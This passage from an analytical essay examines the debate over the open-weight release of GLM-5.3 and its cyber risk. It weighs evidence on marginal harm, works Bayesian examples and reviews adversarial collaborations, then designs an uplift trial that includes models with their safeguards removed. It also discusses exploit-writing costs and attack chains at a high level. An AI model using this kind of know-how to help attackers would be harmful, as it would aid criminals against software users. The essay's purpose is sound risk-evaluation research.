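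Commercial interests may have helped. Z.ai wants investors and customers to believe that its model is nearly as good as the best American ones. CAISI noted in its report on GLM-5.2 that the company had listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and was planning a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) that scores on public benchmarks directly affect the share prices of companies like Z.ai. He also mentioned reports that the company had reached $1 billion in yearly revenue, largely by installing models on customers' own machines. Downloadable weights suit that business.

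Anthropic also benefits if people think GLM-5.3 is very capable, provided they also think it is dangerous. Its report found that its own products resisted every technique that worked on the rival's. That finding may well be correct, but it is also good advertising. Because both companies gained from a high score, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between real adversaries would be. CAISI and Irregular make the case more convincing, although CAISI is part of a government that was then considering restrictions on open models.

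The two companies have different interests in the question of harm, and Lambert also has a professional stake in open models, so neither side should decide which incidents count.

### Compared with what?

In the most quoted result, GLM-5.3 produced 50 exploits and Mythos Preview, a leading closed model, produced 56. This comparison is very weak evidence about marginal risk, because criminals never had access to Mythos Preview.

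A better comparison is with an attacker who had been using GLM-5.2. In Anthropic's second test, switching to GLM-5.3 raises that attacker's success rate from zero to 4%, which is a big change for anyone who can afford many attempts. Cost does not seem to be much of an obstacle, since in one case Anthropic paid $20.40 to have GLM-5.3 write an exploit for an already public flaw. If the attacker would otherwise have used a safeguarded Claude model, the gain depends on how often that model would have refused, and Anthropic's simulations suggest it would have refused very often.

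The openness side prefers to compare the release with what would have happened soon afterwards without it. "If not GLM-5.3, then another model," Lambert wrote on the day of the announcement. On this view, Z.ai only hastened something inevitable. In June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had reported a similar judgement from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He interpreted their cybersecurity agencies as believing that powerful offensive AI could no longer be kept out of malicious hands.

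The lag between open and closed models determines how much time a developer could gain by holding back. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this lag for cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI had not yet tested GLM-5.3, but the dates fit the pattern, since Z.ai announced it just over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

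These figures compare release dates. Lambert thinks Z.ai probably publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, partly for safety testing. If so, the Chinese developers are further behind in what they can build than the release dates suggest, and the more carefully a closed developer tests its model, the smaller the lag will look.

Only the release dates matter to an attacker. But a government estimating how long it has to prepare would do better to count from the day a closed developer first sees a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. That would give the government some extra months if the developer disclosed the ability.

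Casper and colleagues, who study how to manage the risks of open-weight models, write that it is unclear how much risk such models will add compared with closed ones.

### The case that the release did little harm

On 6 October Lambert published a post called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, and he later reprinted its central passage in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). More than a month after the release of the weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos itself in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but that this would have been "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

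One reason is that an exploit is only part of an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in the Firefox browser that could expose a user's files. Lambert agrees that the flaw could have serious consequences, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website and then find a way to profit from the stolen files.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe starts from almost the same observation but reaches a more worrying conclusion. He thinks no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a private AI agent could transform it by helping a little with many tasks. This seems a fair reply to Lambert, since a model that can write exploits can usually do much of the surrounding work too. Neither has measured how much time criminals spend on each step, although it could be measured.

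Supporters of openness also think that defenders need these models. Z.ai argued that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should not depend on a few companies for advanced tools. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) notes that open-weight models are often much cheaper to run than closed ones. Along with GLM-5.3, Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to search code for flaws. Z.ai claimed that by the day of the announcement its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in Linux.

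Anthropic can respond that defenders with restricted access to Mythos Preview had found more flaws, over 10,000 in critical software. The two counts are not comparable, because the companies may count differently and the projects ran for different lengths of time. But they do show that both approaches help defenders. The remaining dispute is over who is left out when a company chooses which defenders get access, and how much attackers gain when access is open to everyone.

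Hugging Face is the best example of a defender that closed models refused to help, and its staff turned to GLM-5.2 instead. But the episode is weak evidence for releasing GLM-5.3, because the older model was good enough for the job. Marginal benefit, like marginal risk, has to be measured against what is already available, and advocates of release seldom make that comparison.

Finding flaws first is also not enough to keep people safe. Suppose a model reveals 1,000 flaws and defenders find 900 of them before any attacker does. Attackers can still use the other 100, as well as the 900 against anyone who hasn't installed the fixes. A model that writes exploits for published flaws with little effort makes those attacks easier. Whether the model helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on how fast defenders can repair their systems, which tests of the model don't measure.

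Lambert also pointed out that, according to public information, most of the known attacks involving AI used closed models, not open ones. Blanco calls this point uncomfortable. The pattern would be expected if closed models were the bigger problem, but also if open models were just as bad, because the developer of a closed model can search its records for misuse and publish a report, as Anthropic has done several times. Nobody keeps such records for a model that runs on a criminal's own computer.

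### What five quiet weeks show

Blanco wrote on 7 October that there were no public reports of serious attacks attributed to GLM-5.3. He added that an attack can happen without anyone attributing it to a particular model. It is unclear how much the lack of reports should count.

Imagine that two experts had made forecasts when the weights came out. The cautious one thinks the release adds serious risk, and on that view she gives a 20% chance that someone will publicly attribute a serious attack to the model within six weeks. Her opponent thinks it adds little risk, and on his view the chance is 2%. (Both figures are invented.) No such attack comes to light. The probability of this was 80% on her view and 98% on his, so the likelihood ratio is

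0.80 / 0.98 ≈ 0.82

That ratio is close to 1, so the absence of an attributed attack is weak evidence. An attributed attack would have given a ratio of 0.20 / 0.02 = 10.

| Belief that the release adds serious risk | After six quiet weeks | After an attributed attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77% | 98% |
| 50% | 45% | 91% |
| 20% | 17% | 71% |

After six weeks without an attributed attack, the experts who started at 80% and 20% are still about 60 points apart. Lambert is right that the lack of an attack favours his side, but only slightly. The cautious expert would have had to put the chance of an attributed attack in that period at about 90% for its absence to count against her as heavily as an attack would have counted for her.

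Slow attribution is part of the reason. Perhaps the cautious expert thinks there is a 60% chance of a serious attack in those six weeks and her opponent thinks 6%, but both expect investigators to trace only one in three such attacks to the model by the deadline, which gives the 20% and 2% above. If investigators could trace every attack immediately, the silence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.94 ≈ 0.43 and would move an undecided person from 50% to 30% instead of 45%.

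One in three may even be too high. Investigators usually want to know who carried out an attack, and they may never learn which model the attackers used. R Street Institute's *Freer is Safer* (2026), for instance, mentions a series of attacks on water utilities that Iran allegedly backed, but doesn't identify the tools used. Sometimes investigators do learn more. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But an agent is a program that uses a model, and open-source agents can use closed models too.

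Lambert's claim about Mythos has a further problem. By the time the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, trusted defenders had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months and had found those 10,000 flaws. A quiet September might mean that such models were never very dangerous or that the head start worked, so it doesn't show what would have happened if everyone had got the weights in April.

Lambert accepted some of these limits from the start. According to Blanco, he wrote in the same post that he still had much to learn about how the cybersecurity world works and that the true answer would take years.

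### Black October

The calm ended in the second half of October, when developers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began to speak of "Black October". Emergency responders told the *Wall Street Journal* that they were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance suspended withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

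Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October. He still largely stood by what he had written but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the whole industry would have to make expensive changes to how it works with software. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had soberly predicted a new era of instability. The revision seems small, but it is hard to say how small because he had never attached a probability to his original view.

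The events are hard to use as evidence for either side. A flood of disclosures could mean that attackers are about to have far more flaws to exploit, or that defenders are finally finding and fixing them. Lambert took the strain on the responders as a sign of "the system working", but a more worried reader could take it to mean that the system was near its limit. Lambert also warned against reading too much into the Binance case, since thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help them.

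Even a clear rise in attacks would not show that open weights had caused it. By October, attackers and defenders could choose among several strong models, some open and some closed. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, on the podcast that accompanies Lambert (2026), the hosts said that Moonshot AI had promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November. After that, anyone who blamed an attack on open weights would also have to work out which release had made the difference.

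### Predictions that can fail

Lambert said that people who warn about open weights had "effectively" made a falsifiable prediction and were "set up to be wrong". When critics replied that nobody serious had predicted a disaster, he looked for examples. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had written, "It would be chaos". Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe".

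The first two are strong claims, and Lambert was entitled to hold people to them. But none of the three has a date, a threshold or a probability. Anthropic's claim can't be proved wrong, since something that could be severe may also turn out not to be. All three were also about Mythos in April, before defenders had made any of their repairs.

Lambert's own forecast has the same weakness, as he more or less admits when he says he should have been more specific about "fine". His version of fine included a clear increase in security incidents. Anthropic's main conclusion in September was that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". Both statements could be true of the same year, so each side could feel vindicated.

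A partial remedy is for both sides to publish predictions about specific events, with deadlines, probabilities and a named judge. The predictions should not all be about rare catastrophes, because it is weak evidence when a rare catastrophe doesn't happen. Suppose the two sides forecast whether, over the next six months, attackers will exploit at least 60 flaws in major software before a fix is available. The cautious side says 70% and the openness side 20%. (These numbers are invented too.) If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5, and if it doesn't, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.80 ≈ 0.38. Either result would change an undecided person's view much more than the six quiet weeks did.

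A count like this would still combine the effects of open and closed models. To separate them, the two sides would need some predictions about attacks in which investigators recover evidence of which model was used. Those cases will be fewer and take longer to appear. On their October podcast, Lambert and his co-host, Florian Brand, asked themselves, "What will change our minds?" Their answer would be most useful if they wrote it down before the next model comes out.

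## When disputes narrowed and when they did not

Lambert and Brand did not ask what would change their minds until after GLM-5.3 was released. The theorists of consciousness had written down what would change theirs years before their results came in, but they kept their theories anyway. Advance agreement is evidently not enough, so this section compares the cases to see what else the successful ones had in common. It also includes two more collaborations from psychology, because both lasted for years and concerned broad questions.

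### Working memory and expert intuition

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep in mind while using it. In *How do scientific views change?*, Cowan, Belletier and colleagues (2020) describe experiments that three teams with rival theories of working memory ran together. Participants saw a few letters, did simple sums for ten seconds and then tried to recall the letters. The teams set the difficulty for each person so that everyone got about 80% right when doing either task alone.

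One theory says that separate systems handle remembering letters and doing sums, so people should do both at once as well as they do either alone. The other two say that the tasks compete for attention, so performance on both should fall. Young adults recalled fewer letters when they also had to do sums, but their arithmetic hardly changed, so each theory got one of the two results right. A study of people aged 18 to 81 also had mixed results. Doing both tasks at once impaired performance more with age, as only Nelson Cowan's theory predicted, but older people were as good as younger ones at favouring one task over the other, which his theory had not predicted.

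All three teams trusted the data. Each adjusted its theory to fit, which made the theories slightly more alike, but Cowan and colleagues admit that the differences "remain rather entrenched". Logie (2023), who led the project, adds in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* that the teams spent the first six months of the four-year project agreeing on the basic experiment and on how to work together. He thought that earlier one-off collaborations had brought "minimal or no change" in the opposing views, which seems too harsh if he was including Latham and Erez.

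The other case involved no experiment. Gary Klein, a psychologist, admires the intuition of experts such as firefighters, while Kahneman is known for documenting the failures of intuition. Despite objections from colleagues in both camps, they spent six or seven years on a joint article and agreed on three conditions under which people can trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman says that they still "did not really agree", because Klein still admired expert intuition and he himself was still critical of it.

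### The cases side by side

In the table, "collaboration" means adversarial collaboration. The table counts the 2023 exercise on AI catastrophe as a forecasting study because the participants suggested questions but did not design and run a test together, although its organisers called it an adversarial collaboration.

| Dispute | Kind | Designed together? | Time to a result | Meaning agreed beforehand? | How far views moved |
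|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does helping to set a goal raise commitment? | Collaboration | Yes | Four experiments | Broadly | Both accepted one explanation |
| Why do people misjudge Linda? | Collaboration | Yes | Three experiments | Yes, but they argued over details | Each conceded a little |
| Does happiness stop rising with income? | Collaboration | Yes, with existing data | No wait for data | Partly | Both signed one explanation |
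| How does working memory work? | Collaboration | Yes | Four-year project | Predictions, for most experiments | Small changes to each theory |
| Which theory of consciousness is right? | Collaboration | Yes | Five to seven years | Yes, in detail | Theorists kept their theories |
| When can one trust expert intuition? | Collaboration without an experiment | Joint article only | Six or seven years | No | Agreed on three conditions, kept their outlooks |
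| Will AI cause extinction? (2022) | Forecasting study | No | Up to 2100 | No | No material change |
| Will AI cause a catastrophe? (2023) | Forecasting study | No | 2030 for most questions | Each person forecast separately | Medians went from 25% to 20% and from 0.10% to 0.12% |
| How likely is a major human-caused outbreak? | Forecasting study with a trial | No | About three months | Each person forecast separately | Median went from 0.3% to 0.2%; nearly half did not move |
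| How dangerous would gpt-oss be? | Developer's own test | No | Before release | No | Nobody measured it |
| Did releasing GLM-5.3 do serious harm? | Public dispute | No | Weeks | No | One critic softened his wording |

### Four explanations

Disputes may narrow when they concern something people can measure. Researchers can measure commitment to a goal, and the dispute about it narrowed a great deal, but the dispute over the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure, barely moved. The dispute over working memory fits this explanation worst. Although the teams measured how much performance fell when people did two tasks at once, repeated each study in a second laboratory and accepted the results, they kept their theories.

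People can also accept a measurement and deny that it matters. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. One guest, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, cites measured falls in loneliness. Another, Andrew Huberman, disputes whether a machine's company is the good that she claims to be measuring, though he does not dispute the measurements.

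Getting results quickly did less to narrow disputes than one might expect. The forecasters learned the result of the biology trial within about three months, and nearly half left their forecasts of an outbreak unchanged. Kahneman and Klein, by contrast, took six or seven years over their dispute about expert intuition and ended up agreeing on a good deal. The extra time may have helped them. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (Blohm, Isik and colleagues, 2024), which drew lessons from 15 teams of neuroscientists with opposing views, found that a long series of online discussions was much more valuable than a single workshop because people could think between meetings. Studies of AI models do need to be quick, but not because quick results are more persuasive.

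Agreement about what the result would mean poorly explains who changed their mind. The consciousness project had the most detailed agreement in the table but fits this explanation worst, while the income project had a looser agreement and ended with a joint explanation. Cowan and colleagues offer a reason why written predictions can have so little effect. Their teams often had to make predictions under time pressure and included some that their theories did not strongly imply. When such a prediction fails, it is only weak evidence against the theory, and the records did not always show which predictions were of this kind.

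Having no advance agreement is still worse. After the release of GLM-5.3, people argued about what the cautious side had predicted. Lambert replied to critics that "it is always about how people hear and internalize your information". He has a point about public debate, but nobody can score a prediction by how people heard it. An advance agreement may do more to help outsiders judge whose predictions were right than to make the parties willing to change their minds.

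The number of inferential steps between the test and the main dispute best fits the pattern in the table. Latham and Erez disagreed about whether participation raises commitment, and their experiments measured that directly. The theorists of consciousness had to reason from electrode readings to brain regions and then to a theory, and each uncertain step weakens the evidence.

In an invented example, two experts initially assign probabilities of 80% and 20% to a disputed claim. A test gives the right answer 90% of the time, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9 for the claim it directly measures. That claim may be the disputed one, or it may be one or more steps away from it. At each step, the next claim has an 80% chance of being true if the previous one is true, and a 20% chance if it is false.

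| Steps from the test to the dispute | Likelihood ratio | First expert afterwards | Second expert afterwards | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 97% | 69% | 28 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 92% | 42% | 50 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 88% | 31% | 57 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 85% | 26% | 59 |

The test cuts the gap from 60 points to 28 when there are no steps, but by about one point when there are three, even though the test is just as accurate and both experts reason correctly.

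Real arguments about AI tend to have several steps. Koçak and colleagues extracted 1,943 conclusions from the podcast, and speakers typically supported each with four to seven premises. On existential risk, the two sides mostly accepted the same current facts and disagreed about causes and forecasts, so another fact about today's models would settle little. (Language models identified the premises, including some that speakers had only implied, so the counts are approximate.)

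Kahneman had relied on studies of priming, such as those in which people made to think of old age walked more slowly. When other researchers discredited much of that work, he publicly retracted his chapter about it. He had changed his mind about the evidence, but he found that his view of how the mind works "didn't change at all".

The Linda study fits this explanation worst. Its experiments tested the disputed wording directly, yet Hertwig and Kahneman each conceded only a little. One reason is that the results were mixed, so perhaps neither should have moved far. Another is that the wording was part of a much larger dispute about human rationality between Kahneman and Gigerenzer, who had taught Hertwig, and the experiments were several steps away from that larger dispute. The second reason is a bit too convenient, because one can find extra steps in almost any dispute that failed to narrow,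 so the number of steps is informative only if people count them before the test.

Eleven cases are too few to separate these explanations. Direct questions also tend to be measurable and quick to answer, and the cases were included because they were documented, so they may not be typical.

A fifth explanation, which fits the two greatest successes, is that neither side had to be wrong. Latham and Erez had both reported sound results, as had Killingsworth and Kahneman, so they only had to find out why the results differed. Some of the teams that Blohm and colleagues followed discovered that they had been using the same words for different things, and their controversy largely disappeared. Parts of the dispute over open weights may be like this, especially where people use different comparators without noticing. But someone who thinks a release will cause a disaster and someone who thinks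 it won't can't both be right.

### The argument for making the method routine

Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your enemies close*, argue that the usual reforms of science, such as registering plans in advance and sharing data, still let researchers choose definitions that protect their favourite theory. For example, two laboratories could each register a study of uplift, with one counting any time saved and the other counting only completed attacks. Both could be transparent without testing the other's claim. An opponent who helps to design the study will object to a convenient definition before anyone collects data. Clark and colleagues therefore want far more adversarial collaborations, and want journals to build them into peer review.

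Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the paper, founded the Adversarial Collaboration Project with Cory Clark to put this into practice. Its rules are much like Kahneman's and require participants to describe each other's positions fairly.

The argument about definitions is persuasive, and the working-memory teams found much the same in practice. Cowan and colleagues suspect that any one of the three teams, given the same data, would have written a discussion that favoured its own theory. The evidence that the method produces better research is weaker. Most of the participants Isch and colleagues questioned rated their collaboration above their other work, and nobody rated it lower, but they were judging their own papers.

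Opponents can also agree on a test and still disagree about what makes a test good. In *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)*, the philosopher of statistics Mayo (2025) points out that some researchers count a result as support whenever it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. She also asks whether the test would probably have shown the hypothesis to be false if it were. If researchers try twenty analyses and report only the one that fits best, they would probably have found an impressive fit even if the hypothesis were false. A likelihood ratio that ignores the other nineteen analyses will exaggerate the evidence.

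### Counting changed minds

The survey by Isch and colleagues comes closest to a systematic count of outcomes. They searched for published collaborations, added some that colleagues recommended, and contacted all 87 participants in 18 projects. Of the 29 who answered, ten said someone's beliefs had shifted, seven said nobody's had, and twelve gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated". One of the twelve objected that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science. Five complained that their opponents had not changed their views as much as the evidence warranted. Isch and colleagues knew of no collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat.

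An arbiter of several projects said, "I don't think I have seen anybody entirely change their mind", but added that the results had not warranted a complete change. That explanation is reasonable, since both sides often turn out to have exaggerated, but the survey can't test it because nobody recorded the participants' beliefs before and after the projects.

Such a count mostly misses failed projects, though Isch and colleagues did find one that ended with the two sides publishing separately. Even among the 87 people they contacted, the share who would have reported a change could be anywhere from 11% (10 people), if none of the 58 who did not answer would have reported one, to 78%, if all of them would have.

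A complete count of attempts at adversarial collaboration would have to include every invitation. An invitation may lead to a study, a refusal or nothing, and surveys are likely to include only the studies. Kahneman once proposed a collaboration to two friends who had written an aggressive comment on his work, and they turned him down, one of them because he thought a controversy would be more interesting. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers proposes a collaboration with critics who say that training and teamwork did not really improve forecasters' abilities.

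Advocates reply that journals can remove part of this bias by accepting a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. This helps when a project produces a dull or embarrassing finding, but not when opponents never agree on a plan.

### Willing participants and polite compromises

People who volunteer to work with an opponent may be unusually open-minded. The psychologist Chris Ferguson, in an exchange with Clark and Lee Jussim published as *Adversarial Collaborations*, says that the projects he has joined seem to work best among people who like each other and think it is "cool" if they turn out to be wrong. He adds that in many fields the rivals have spent years trying to destroy one another. Jussim mostly agrees but considers this a practical difficulty, not an objection to the method. His own experience supports Ferguson, since he accepted an invitation from a rival in stereotype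 research partly because it suggested there would be no hostility.

Clark is more optimistic. She told Times Higher Education, in *‘Adversarial collaboration’ makes feuding scholars work together*, that many researchers responded enthusiastically when her team approached them, but people who accept such an invitation are volunteers too. Her team had by then helped with about 15 collaborations, on subjects as heated as racial bias.

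This objection makes the record look worse. If the participants were unusually open-minded, they should have changed their minds more than other people would, but most changed very little. If so, a successful collaboration also may not persuade the rest of either camp. Kahneman and Klein became close friends, but their colleagues had not wanted them to collaborate.

Experts can also compromise without changing their beliefs. In the 1990s, a journal editor suggested that Cowan and a critic, Michel Treisman, run a study together. When they could not agree on what the results meant, the editor offered to split the discussion section. Cowan thought there was too little space for two discussions, so they settled on wording that both could accept. Cowan and colleagues admit that the prospect of publishing in a prestigious journal "made compromise easier". A reader who saw only the article could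 have mistaken the compromise for agreement.

The usual way to keep a joint paper from hiding disagreement behind vague wording is to print the disagreement, as Hertwig and Kahneman did. Blohm and colleagues, who also worry about "watering down" a debate, suggest writing parts of the paper as a dialogue so that readers can see who holds which view. Neither method shows whether people who signed a statement believe it. Checking that would require forecasts that the participants make privately.

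### Is changing minds the goal?

Several people who run these projects would object to the last column of the table. Lucia Melloni, a leader of the consciousness project, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that it is "not necessary, not even wanted" for theorists to change their minds. Mayo thinks the projects mainly benefit sceptical members of the public, who can see how fragile the claims behind a policy are.

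Outsiders can learn from a dispute that the experts never resolve, but it is hard to see how a project could fail if no one has to concede anything. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) sets a stricter standard for disputes that experiments can't readily settle. One person defends a theory and the other, after learning to present it at its strongest, attacks it. The project succeeds only if the defender concedes that the theory needs new ideas, or the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument has answered an objection. If the defender can answer everything with familiar arguments, there is nothing to publish. The two participants still decide what counts as non-obvious, so a friendly pair could pass too easily, but other people can check the specific concession behind each success.

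### Whether anyone has tried this with open weights

A search of research preprints and news coverage found no adversarial collaboration on the risks of open-weight models that anyone had run or announced by early December 2026, though a private or little-publicised one could exist.

In public, the two camps have mostly organised separately. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that days after the open letter of July 2026, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence. The alliance may produce useful tools, but its purpose is not to test whether its members are right about open weights. Casper and colleagues call for open evaluations and a collective effort to develop a science of managing the risks. This would help, but people can share evaluations without agreeing on what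 a result would mean.

Much of what a collaboration would need already exists in Active Site's trial, the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional forecasts, the framework by Kapoor and colleagues, and OpenAI's worst-case tests. But in none of these projects did the cautious side and the openness side choose a test together and say beforehand how much each result should change their views.

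## Choosing the question and the comparison for a test of open weights

A joint test needs a narrower question than "are open weights dangerous?" That question names no model, period or alternative, so whatever the result, each camp could say it had meant something else. Both camps could accept a question about one named model: how much more harm should we expect if its developer publishes the weights now than if it doesn't?

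### The quantity in dispute

As a formula:

added harm = E(harm before date T if the developer releases the weights now) − E(harm before date T if it does not)

E means the expected value, which is the probability-weighted average of all possible outcomes. This is the marginal risk of the release up to a deadline, and the parties have to agree on several details before anyone can estimate it.

The test needs a unit of harm, such as deaths for biology and dollars for cyberattacks. It should measure net harm, so that attacks defenders prevent with the model's help count in favour of the release. It leaves out privacy and political freedom, because no trial can measure how many deaths they are worth. The deadline might be two years away, which gives harm some time to appear without requiring anyone to forecast the distant future.

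The parties also have to say what the developer would do if it didn't publish the weights. It might offer the model as a closed service with safeguards, or not offer it at all. A closed service would also give attackers some help, so publishing the weights would add less help than if the model were otherwise unavailable.

Finally, they need to estimate when someone else would release an equivalent. If that happens after L years, before the deadline, and harm is otherwise steady, then

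added harm ≈ (yearly harm with the model − yearly harm without it) × L

"Equivalent" also needs a definition, such as an open-weight model that scores within three points of the candidate on named tests. Mozilla puts the lag between open and closed models at about four months, while Zhang cites an Epoch AI estimate of six months to a year. Neither figure measures exactly how long a second open model would take to match the first, but if one expert used four months and another used twelve, their estimates of the added harm would differ threefold even if they agreed on everything else.

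The second formula is only approximate because a release can have effects that outlast L. For example, other developers may build on the weights. If the developer withholds the weights, defenders may use the time to prepare, so the equivalent does less damage when it comes.

### Which links a test can reach

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break yearly harm into four factors:

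yearly harm = attackers × attempts by each × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attack has several steps and each must work, so its chance of success is itself a product of the chances at each step. The table applies this to one kind of cybercrime, using invented figures.

| Link | Weights withheld | Weights released | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals who try in a year | 200 | 300 | Forecast |
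| Attempts by each | 5 | 6 | Forecast, helped by measured costs |
| Finds a flaw nobody has fixed | 40% | 50% | Test attackers, forecast defenders |
| Breaks in through it | 25% | 30% | Test |
| Gets paid | 20% | 20% | Past cases and forecast |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million | Past cases and forecast |
| **Damage a year** | **$20 million** | **$54 million** | |

The release adds $34 million in damage a year, or about $11 million if an equivalent model appears after four months. The 50% figure already accounts for defenders using the model to fix flaws first. Without that, criminals would find an unfixed flaw 60% of the time, and the yearly damage would be about $65 million.

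The model's own capability has no row because it affects several of the other rows. Tests of the model alone can measure that capability, but only a trial can show what people achieve with the model.

In this example, a trial could measure little more than the two middle steps. Their combined chance of success rises from 10% to 15%, a factor of 1.5, while total damage rises by a factor of 2.7. The rest comes from more people trying more often, which no laboratory can observe. Real estimates are similar. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same chain to nine kinds of attack and finds that all four factors contribute to the added risk and none dominates. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Its baseline is also an attacker with little or no AI, which is the wrong comparison for a decision about a single release.

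In biology, even a convincing trial would not settle how much the risk of an outbreak would rise. Forecasters told Parry and colleagues that if a repeat of Active Site's laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, they would expect human-caused outbreaks to be about twice as likely. Someone could accept every measurement in such a trial and still think the outbreak risk would rise by a tenth, or fivefold.

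Murray and colleagues warn that splitting the chain into smaller steps can make the total estimate worse, even though each step is easier to estimate. A detailed chain leaves out routes that nobody thought of, and experts may picture a different attack at each step, so that the product of their estimates doesn't describe any possible attack. The parties should probably split a step only where they disagree about it or can test part of it.

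### Four conditions

The testable links call for a randomized controlled trial with four groups. Everyone can search the web, and three of the groups also have a model:

- **Web:** no AI at all.
- **Closed:** a leading closed model with its usual safeguards.
- **Older open:** the best open-weight model already available, with its safeguards removed.
- **Candidate:** the model that the developer may release, with its safeguards inactive.

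If the organisers give the candidate extra training to make it as dangerous as possible, they should give the older open model the same treatment. OpenAI did not do this for the rivals of gpt-oss.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Candidate and web | How much a model like this helps, compared with having no AI |
| Candidate and closed | What an attacker gains by switching from a safeguarded service |
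| Candidate and older open | What this release adds for people who already download models |
| Older open and web | What earlier releases have already added |
| Closed and web | How much help a safeguarded service gives anyway |

The comparison between the candidate and the older open model matters most for the release decision, unless the closed model is more useful to attackers than the older open one. The cautious side has good reason to want the older open model compared with web search too, because that would show how much risk has built up over a series of releases that each looked harmless.

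The comparison with the closed model is harder to interpret because the two models differ in ability as well as in safeguards. A more capable closed model that often refuses requests might help users as much as a less capable open model that never refuses. To isolate the effect of the safeguards, the organisers could add a fifth group that uses the candidate model through a service with safeguards.

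For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of this kind, and the choice of control group came up as a central difficulty. People now use AI for so much that a group without it is increasingly artificial. It is also hard to stop a control group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines now include AI and that participants can consult a chatbot at home. Active Site blocked AI on the laptops it supplied, but four of the 76 people in its internet group still admitted to using it occasionally. Some interviewees recommended an amnesty at the end of the trial, so that people who cheated can say so without penalty and the researchers can exclude their data.

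Participants will know whether they have an AI model, and those who have one may try harder or persist longer because they expect it to help. But the organisers can hide which model it is by using aliases, as Beam's developer did in a small trial described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Participants may still recognise a closed model by its refusals.

### Novices, trained users and organised groups

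Average uplift across everyone who might misuse a model would mean very little. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user. People working alone gain information and help fixing problems, but their lack of skill still limits them. An organised group can divide the work and use the same information to mount a working operation. States gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, though a small improvement in their abilities may have greater consequences.

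The answers for novices and trained people can't simply be averaged, because which group matters more depends on how many people in each would try, and that has to be forecast. Suppose a release raises novices' chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, and trained people's from 10% to 12%. The novices' chance has doubled, but the trained people's has risen by twenty times as many percentage points. If 1,000 novices and 20 trained people try, the release adds an average of one success among the novices and 0.4 among the trained people. If only 100 novices try, it adds 0.1 among the novices, which is less than among the trained people.

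Tse and colleagues distinguish between ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and attackers with the resources of an AI developer. Ordinary users can download open models that a skilled team has stripped of safeguards, so novices in the trial should get the open models with their safeguards removed.

Real attackers will not volunteer, so organisers must use stand-ins such as students and professionals. Stand-ins have less at stake, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that incentives may dramatically affect how well participants do. A bonus for success would help, as would practice with the models. One of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected that a person who had never used generative AI would gain little from it at first, but might gain much more after six months.

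Organised groups are the hardest to test. Teammates share what they learn, so the organisers must assign whole teams to conditions, and the sample size is then the number of teams. A trial that needs 46 participants working alone in each condition would instead need 46 teams in each, or 920 people across four conditions with five people to a team. A few closely observed team exercises are more realistic, but they can't measure a difference in success rates with any precision.

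### Harmless substitutes

The organisers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus or break into a hospital's computers, so they need harmless tasks that require the same skills. In biology, Active Site had people produce a virus that does not cause disease. In cybersecurity, participants can attack practice networks or solve puzzles from hacking competitions.

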